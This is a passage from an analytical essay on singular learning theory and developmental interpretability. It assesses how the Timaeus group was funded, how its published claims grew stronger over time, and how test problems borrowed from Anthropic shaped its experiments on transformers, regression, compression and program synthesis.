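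Manifund credits a fifth of that grant to Timaeus and calculates that the 2023 donations earned a 53-fold return. That return measures how willing later funders were to give, which is poor evidence about whether SLT is correct. The grant is also not specifically for SLT, since Resolution plans to work on several approaches, including game theory and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily judge).

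The field is still small. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on it full time, and its list of recent results includes work that does not use SLT.

### Papers and partnerships

Timaeus and its collaborators have published in several of the usual venues for machine-learning research: the conferences AISTATS, ICLR and ICML, and the journal TMLR.

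| Paper | Venue | Main test systems |
|---|---|---|
| *The Local Learning Coefficient* | AISTATS 2025 | Mostly networks unrelated to Anthropic's two problems |
| *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* | ICLR 2025, as a spotlight paper | The small language model with induction heads |
| *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* | TMLR | The same language model, and linear regression |
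| *Patterning* | ICML 2026 | The same language model, and bracket matching |

An earlier version of the TMLR paper also won a best-paper award at a 2024 ICML workshop on learning dynamics, according to the project's website, *Developmental Interpretability*. Induction heads feature in three of these four papers. Reviewers had evidently come to regard the work as respectable machine-learning research, though they could accept a paper without accepting the whole theory behind it.

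Hoogland and Murfet also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which TMLR published in September 2025. Their co-authors include Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This collaboration suggests that people in the established field saw developmental interpretability as part of it, but we can't infer from it what the co-authors thought of the LLC.

The partnership with AISI included funding and two joint projects. One, "singular psychometrics", was about whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that had learned to solve the problems. The other was about how far a model can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal its weights. Timaeus never published the psychometrics project. Hoogland later said it had become less valuable because other researchers had independently taken up some of its main ideas,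 and that some of the rest went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which AISI funded.

SLT is also part of the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme that UK AISI's alignment team ran. *Learning Theory*, one of the project's research agendas, suggests using the LLC to distinguish phases of training and cites Chen and colleagues. It asks whether LLCs could predict changes in a model's capability or honesty, and whether susceptibilities could show what change in the training data would produce a desired change in behaviour.

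These are open questions in a long list that also covers batch sizes, scaling laws and many other subjects. AISI considered SLT worth investigating but had not concluded that the methods work. It was already working with Timaeus, so its judgement in the agenda wasn't fully independent.

### From "suggestive evidence" to "validated"

The group has described its results with very different degrees of confidence. In February 2024, *Timaeus's First Four Months* reported that research since the launch had "significantly reduced" two main uncertainties, which were whether SLT is useful in deep learning and whether structure forms in phase transitions.

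On the first, they cited the accurate LLC estimates in deep linear networks. They also wrote that changes in the LLC "predict" phase transitions in toy models, deep linear networks and small transformers. "Predict" is too strong for the toy model's SGD runs and the transformers, where the estimated LLC only changed along with the network.

The researchers were more careful in their claims about the toy model than about transformers. They noted that their detailed analysis of the toy model covered a special case, and that the transitions "appear to be consistent" with singular learning theory's definition. After studying two small transformers, they stated that learning in transformers is organised around discrete stages.

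The group also conceded that the changes in the transformers were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so it had started to call them developmental stages instead of phase transitions. The new name was more accurate, but it also made the original hypothesis easier to satisfy. A slow change between two plateaus in the LLC curve now counted as evidence for it, although the July 2023 plan had presented gradual learning as one way the programme could fail.

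The group made bolder claims when it asked for money later in 2024. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a funding request that raised $80,680, states that the group had "confirmed that phase transitions are real" and that it expected LLC estimation to become widely used in AI safety. Timaeus then listed "we validated SLT within deep learning theory" among its successes of 2024.

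The predictions the review refers to are that networks learn in stages, that the stages correspond to structures in the training data, and that changes in local geometry reveal them. But saddle-to-saddle theories also predict stages, and most of the evidence about local geometry comes from easy tests of detection.

For the transformer experiments, the journal paper claims only "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development. The review lists that paper as still under review, so Timaeus was announcing validation before the more cautious version had come out. The two probably differ partly because the review was also meant to attract staff and supporters, while journal referees are supposed to check each claim against the evidence.

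The review also relied on other papers. In the most relevant one, Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression with a limited number M of different tasks. When M was small, the networks memorised the tasks, and when it was large, they learned a general method that also works on new tasks. At intermediate values of M, they learned the general method first and then moved to the memorised solution. The estimated LLC of the memorised solution rose with M, which means that the solution became more complex with more tasks to memorise.

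This fits the free energy formula well, and it is closer to a test of SLT's central trade-off than the induction-head study was. But the problem came from Raventós and colleagues, not Anthropic, so some of the best support for the word "validated" comes from outside the two borrowed problems.

Timaeus also acknowledged that validating the science did not show that the methods would work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that they would make AI safer. Some readers repeated the claim of validation without these limits. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written for Manifund, Richardson said that the programme's key insight about phase transitions seemed to have been validated, while admitting to only a shallow understanding of the research.

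### What the choice of problems contributed

The first grant came in August 2023, before Chen and colleagues published the toy-model paper that October, so it can't have been a reward for the test results. But the regrantors knew which tests the group had in mind, because the funding request on Manifund consisted of the first phase of the July 2023 plan. A definite plan with familiar problems may well have made the group easier to fund.

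But the recorded reasons for the funding are mostly about the people involved. Richardson explains that Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, had mentored Hoogland and so knew more about the likely value of the work than an outsider could. Richardson also mentions endorsements from Kosoy and Wentworth, and the team's experience of running the 2023 summit. Hoogland thought that the regrantors' public backing gave the new programme credibility and helped it raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund also believes that public comments by Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, likely helped.

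Both test cases were complete by the time of the Open Philanthropy grants in 2025, so they could have influenced the decision. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) does not mention them in its public explanation. It says that SLT might explain how training data and architecture determine generalisation, which could be useful for alignment. The two cases tested the theory's account of generalisation less than any other part. But the explanation is only one sentence long, and the test cases may still have persuaded the funder that the team could produce results.

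Scaling the estimator was probably important too. In its review of 2024, Timaeus says that estimating the LLC on models with billions of parameters removed its main worries about tractability. Resolution recommends Murfet's research as a rare case of pure theory with practical applications at that scale. Neither the toy model nor the 3-million-parameter transformer could have shown that the method works on models that large.

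The group also worked hard to build a community. Timaeus lists events in Berkeley, Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford between June and November 2023. The Berkeley summit took place before anyone had published an SLT result on either problem, so many attendees presumably came for the mathematics or for its possible use in alignment.

More money was also available by 2026. Resolution describes a rapid expansion of AI safety funding, and its own grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution based its case for support largely on automating alignment research and combining several theoretical approaches.

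Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI and informally advised Timaeus, was sympathetic but still sceptical after both studies were public. In a comment on the 2024 funding request, Gleave praised the team's execution and gave it some credit for popularising the study of networks during training. But Gleave had not evaluated the research in depth and did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable. Other elegant theories, such as the neural tangent kernel (a simplified description of very wide networks), had explained less than people hoped.

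The borrowed problems probably mattered most after the theory had attracted initial interest. They gave the group something definite to publish, and readers who knew what an induction head was could judge whether the LLC had detected one. It is hard to say how much this added without knowing what would have happened if the same people had tested SLT on problems of their own. Work by Carroll and colleagues suggests the group could have found good problems elsewhere.

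### The labs

People at the major labs learned of the research early, as the group had given talks at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI by February 2024. Manifund lists Hubinger as a research scientist at Anthropic, but the 2023 grant came from Hubinger's Manifund budget, not from the company. In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported on the merger that created Resolution but did not assess the LLC.

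Interest of this kind is much weaker evidence than use. *Timaeus's First Four Months*, the review of 2024 and Hoogland's closing report of August 2026 mention no case of these labs using LLC methods, although Timaeus would have had good reason to mention one. In its list of successful early grants, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that DeepMind and Anthropic use tools from Neuronpedia, an interpretability project, and that Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. For Timaeus, it cites the organisation's growth and the $160 million.

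Someone at the labs may have tried the LLC without publishing the result, since the labs do much of their research in private. But the founders of Resolution, who include Murfet and Hoogland, wrote in 2026 that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. They also argued that the labs' mostly empirical strategy neglects promising theoretical ideas. So Murfet and Hoogland evidently did not think SLT had already changed how the labs train their models.

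In 2023, the group had expected new alignment techniques within two years. Progress has been much slower, judging by the four applied projects in the 2024 funding request, although Timaeus received only about an eighth of the money it asked for. According to Timaeus, it never started the project on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) and did not build its planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Work on test evaluation and simplicity biases continued in other papers.

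Someone else did complete a similar backdoor project, using the Bayesian influence function. This Timaeus method, closely related to the refined LLC, estimates how training examples affect a model's predictions. The project is a better sign of adoption than a talk or a grant, because an outside researcher chose the tool and found that it worked on a safety problem.

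## Did the borrowed problems confine the theory to the lab's questions?

The borrowed problems largely confined the interpretability methods built from SLT. Until 2026, the researchers who developed these methods kept studying the same small transformer and the same induction circuit. Work on the theory itself was less confined, and some of it revealed features of SLT that Anthropic's problems could not.

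### What stayed borrowed

Baker and colleagues say they followed Anthropic's papers, and Timaeus's earlier ones, in studying two-layer transformers without MLPs. Wang and colleagues then reused the same 3-million-parameter model and took their list of previous-token and induction heads from the earlier stage study. Each decision was sensible, since a new method is easier to check on a model whose parts are familiar. But the resulting papers provide almost no evidence about MLPs, which most language models have.

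The choice of what to measure also came from the lab. A susceptibility can be defined for any subset of the weights, but the researchers measured attention heads, the units in which Anthropic had described the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues point out that the same analysis would work for other weights, such as those that encode tokens, but they left these out. Researchers who measure heads are well placed to rediscover a circuit made of heads, but they might miss a structure that doesn't line up with individual heads.

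The clearest sign that the borrowed problems confined the theory is in the patterning paper of January 2026. Wang and Murfet made the induction circuit their first target, more than three years after Anthropic described its role in in-context learning. SLT researchers had discovered the spacing fin themselves, but Wang and Murfet put their experiments on it in an appendix, as sanity checks. In the same month, Gordon and colleagues moved to an ordinary language model, but they compared their clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a method Anthropic had helped develop.

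A more charitable explanation is that few alternatives existed. Ji and colleagues found no independently identified mechanism for testing SLT in a pretrained language model, so they had to identify one themselves. They chose nested brackets because a known algorithm gives the exact value of every intermediate quantity, such as the current nesting depth. They worked out a five-stage circuit in Pythia-1B using only interventions, before comparing it with the geometry of the loss at 154 checkpoints.

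Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its causal effect (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it doesn't show that geometry can be used to identify a circuit's components. The study does show how much work Timaeus saved by using a circuit Anthropic had already explained.

### General and memorised solutions

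The best SLT experiment on a borrowed problem concerns linear regression. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) takes its design from Raventós and colleagues. As in Hoogland and colleagues' regression task, y = t · x + noise, each sequence has 16 pairs and each x has eight numbers, but the hidden t comes from a fixed list of M "tasks". A network can estimate t in two ways.

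One is ridge regression, which assumes that t could be any list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X and Y hold the examples seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This works equally well on tasks that never appeared in training. The other way is to memorise the M tasks and average them, giving task m the weight

exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − tₘ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

so that tasks which fit the examples count for more. The memorised solution is more accurate on the training tasks and worse on new ones.

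The free energy formula suggests how the outcome should depend on M. With few tasks, the memorised solution is both more accurate and simpler, so a network should go straight to it. With more tasks, the memorised solution is still more accurate but has a higher LLC, so a network should approach ridge regression first and move to the memorised solution later. With very many tasks, memorising them adds little accuracy and much complexity, so ridge regression should last until the end of training.

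Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, or on an unlimited supply. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorised solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression. Networks trained on between 16 and 128 tasks made the predicted detour, in which their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. The LLC estimate for the memorised solution rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number where the detours began.

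The test is clean because the two solutions have exact definitions and M changes the balance between them. But Panwar and colleagues had already observed the detour, so the prediction was not blind. Carroll and colleagues also estimated LLCs only for fully trained networks, so their value for ridge regression came from networks with many tasks rather than from the ones making the detour. Their estimates for the memorised solution unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks.

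For any finite M, the memorised solution has a lower loss than ridge regression, so a Bayesian learner with enough data should always end up there. But the networks above the threshold never moved from ridge regression to memorisation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity or training time, or that SGD may differ from Bayesian learning here.

Other theorists have since worked on the same problem. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses kernel regression, which predicts an output from the outputs of similar examples, and notes that some earlier solvable models could not represent the memorised solution. Having several competing explanations for one problem is useful to SLT because they can be compared directly, and the toy model of superposition has not attracted such comparisons.

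### Sorting lists

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) used a task from McDougall in which a network has to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Although the task was new to SLT, the researchers took a familiar approach, using the method from Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits to analyse the two heads of a one-layer attention-only transformer.

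The LLC rose while the network learned to sort, then levelled off while both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, each head specialised in its own range, and the LLC fell. The rank of the heads' matrices, the number of independent directions they use, fell during the same stage. The LLC still fell when the researchers removed weight decay.

Unlike in stage LM3 of the language model, a separate measure and a visible division of labour both suggest that the falling LLC indicates a simpler solution. When Urdshals and Urdshals reduced the average gap between numbers in each list from 4.7 to about 2.2, one head instead learned to copy numbers and the other to suppress copying.

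### Compressing Pythia

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* starts from a question in information theory, which is how many bits one needs to store a trained network. Suppose we round each of its d parameters to a grid with spacing h. Each cell of the grid has volume hᵈ, and rounding is likely to be safe if a cell is no larger than the region where the loss rises by less than ε. That region has a volume of roughly ε^λ, so the number of bits per parameter is about

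b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

A network with a higher LLC should therefore need a finer grid. The researchers tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many checkpoints, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, the number of grid levels required rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98).

They call this an independent check on LLC estimates in large models, which is partly right because rounding the weights doesn't use SGLD. But both quantities rose during training, and two rising curves can correlate well for many reasons. The linear fits also exclude some checkpoints.

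The formula hardly applies at this tolerance. When ε is 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ is at most d/2, so the formula gives at most half a bit per parameter. Even a choice between two values takes a whole bit, so the terms the formula omits must account for most of the storage. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the results show a straight line for the number of levels itself. The experiment supports a link between the LLC and compressibility but doesn't confirm the formula.

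### Turing machines

SLT had its own test problem before anyone applied it to Anthropic's. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) studied how to infer a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It replaced the discrete codes of Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, with a continuous space of uncertain codes, and estimated learning coefficients in that space. One example, detectA, is the task of deciding whether a string contains the letter A.

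Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, developed this line of work further. In their model, a universal machine runs a program by reading its code from a tape, and each reading may contain an error. For each entry i of the code, they define gᵢ(x) as the number of ways in which a single error in that entry can spoil the output for input x. Near a correct program, the second derivatives of H, a polynomial with the same relevant geometry as the loss, are

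½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)]

where wᵢ measures the uncertainty about entry i, and E is the average over inputs. If errors in two entries always do the same damage to the same inputs, the corresponding rows of this matrix are identical and the program is degenerate. The geometry therefore depends on how the parts of a program work together, and two programs that compute the same function can have different LLCs.

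The most striking example is error correction. If a program can recover from any single error, every gᵢ is zero and so are all the second derivatives. The third derivatives also vanish, because each of their terms contains an effect of a single error. The loss therefore starts to rise only at fourth order, as in the one-parameter example w⁴. The pentagon, the hexagon and the deep linear networks all lacked this kind of degeneracy, so in this respect SLT's own problem shows what is distinctive about the theory better than the borrowed ones do.

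The disadvantage is that nobody trains a language model by adjusting the code of a Turing machine. Murfet and Troiani also acknowledge that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure, so they can support their claim only with examples. Timaeus nevertheless hoped this work would lead to practical tools. In its review of 2024, it wrote that in the most ambitious case it expected to read control flow, recursion and error correction directly from the loss landscape, a goal that came from the theory of computation rather than from Anthropic's papers.

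A later paper returns to the question of what the LLC has to do with ordinary simplicity, which Skalse and Murfet had debated in 2023. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider M(z), the probability that a universal computer fed with random bits produces an output beginning with z. Strings with short programs have a high M. For data from a suitable statistical model, they prove that

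−log M ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The right-hand side is SLT's formula for the model's free energy. Data that a low-λ model fits well therefore have a short description, apart from the fixed length needed to describe the model. This only partly answers Skalse's objection. The result is an upper bound, and for a large network the fixed length could be enormous. It also doesn't imply that a low-LLC solution inside a network computes a simple function.

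### How the balance changed

The main papers show a wider range of problems from 2025, though the older ones did not disappear.

| Date | Work | Origin of the problem or model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | *Geometry of Program Synthesis* | SLT research |
| October 2023 | Chen and colleagues | Anthropic's toy model |
| February 2024 | Hoogland and colleagues | Anthropic's attention-only transformers, and linear regression |
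| January 2025 | Carroll and colleagues | Raventós and colleagues |
| 2025 | Urdshals and Urdshals | McDougall's sorting task |
| April 2025 | Baker and colleagues | The small transformer with induction heads |
| April 2025 | Murfet and Troiani | SLT research |
| August 2025 | Wang and colleagues | The same small transformer |
| October 2025 | *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | Model compression |
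| January 2026 | Wang and Murfet | The induction circuit, and a bracket task from Li and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Gordon and colleagues | Pythia-14M, with sparse autoencoders for comparison |
| September 2026 | Troiani and Murfet | Theory of computation |
| November 2026 | Ji and colleagues | Nested brackets in Pythia-1B |

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's problems were the main tests of whether networks develop as SLT suggests. Linear regression was already a second setting, so researchers never depended on those problems entirely. From January 2025, they also had problems that let them compare specific solutions.

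The interpretability methods changed more slowly, with new models and tasks appearing mainly in 2026.

### If superposition was the wrong explanation

Researchers who borrow a problem also borrow the reason for thinking it important. Superposition seemed important partly because it offered an explanation for why many neurons respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, that this explanation was wrong for the early evidence from image models.

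Cammarata had helped produce that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as though the network were storing it there. Cammarata now argues that no later part of the network uses the combination, so the network was never storing the car feature in those neurons.

The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer once seemed almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data, Cammarata judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B found one main function in roughly 90% of the cases examined.

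Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. It is too early to abandon superposition because of it. Even if Cammarata is right, the mathematics of the toy model would be unaffected, since the exact LLCs are facts about that particular network. The sampled switch from pentagon to hexagon would also remain evidence for the free energy formula, with the same doubt about the factor of two, because a formula for Bayesian learning can be tested on a network that doesn't resemble a language model.

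If large networks don't pack unrelated features together, the results would be much less relevant to them. There would be less reason to expect rearrangements like the toy model's in large networks, and less reason for safety researchers to want to detect them. Chen and colleagues' experiments could not have shown whether large networks use superposition, because they used a network and data that Anthropic had designed to produce it.

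Sparse autoencoders would also become a less natural standard of comparison, because researchers use them to separate features that they believe the neurons have mixed together. If the neurons are already interpretable, Gordon and colleagues could compare their clusters with neurons directly. The induction-head results are safer, since they concern attention heads in a model with no MLP neurons.

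The essay's evidence about neurons doesn't fully settle the matter for the toy model either. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes a neuron that responds to several features from a layer that has more features than dimensions, and the toy model is about the latter. Rotating all its arrows together doesn't change the loss, so its two hidden neurons have no special meaning. In the small transformer, 5,000 tokens share 256 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap whatever the neurons in other models do. This shows that clean neurons and overlapping directions can coexist, though it doesn't prove that the transformer treats each token as a separate feature.

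Cammarata's account could give SLT a new problem to study. A network with one neuron for all cars is presumably simpler and less accurate than one with a neuron for each kind. The free energy formula describes this trade-off, and researchers could test it with related features, unlike those in Anthropic's toy model.

### A theory that set its own problem

Researchers in a neighbouring programme designed a test around their theory instead of borrowing one. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) started from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. One co-author, Gietelink Oldenziel, had been the first to suggest applying SLT to alignment.

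They generated their data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer which state the model is probably in. Suppose a process repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts with no idea of the position and sees a 1 should expect the random bit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the observer now knows the position.

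In general, if η lists the probabilities of the states, seeing token x changes it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of each move that emits x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, with three states and three tokens, the points reached by repeated updates form an intricate fractal.

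Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would contain this fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional internal activity to the triangle, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points gathered at the triangle's centre instead, so the fractal was not simply a product of the regression.

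A second process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token, so beliefs can be distinguished from next-token predictions. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The match required activity from all the layers together, because no single layer contained the whole geometry.

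Because Shai and colleagues chose their own problem, they could predict a specific structure, a fractal, that nobody had seen in a transformer. A fractal is unlikely to appear by accident, whereas many changes in a network could bend an LLC curve. They also knew the correct belief for every input without having to reverse-engineer a circuit first.

The drawback was that Shai and colleagues' experiments were far removed from real language models. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has, and calculating them exactly would be intractable. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can describe any set of token sequences, but that doesn't help anyone calculate the right geometry for English. They also showed that the network represents beliefs,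 but not how it updates them. Induction heads, by contrast, occur in ordinary language models, so researchers who study them in a small network can look for the same mechanism in a larger one.

Shai and colleagues also found that the fractal emerged gradually across the points in training they examined. SLT's borrowed problems were chosen for their sudden changes, so they were unlikely to reveal gradual development like this.
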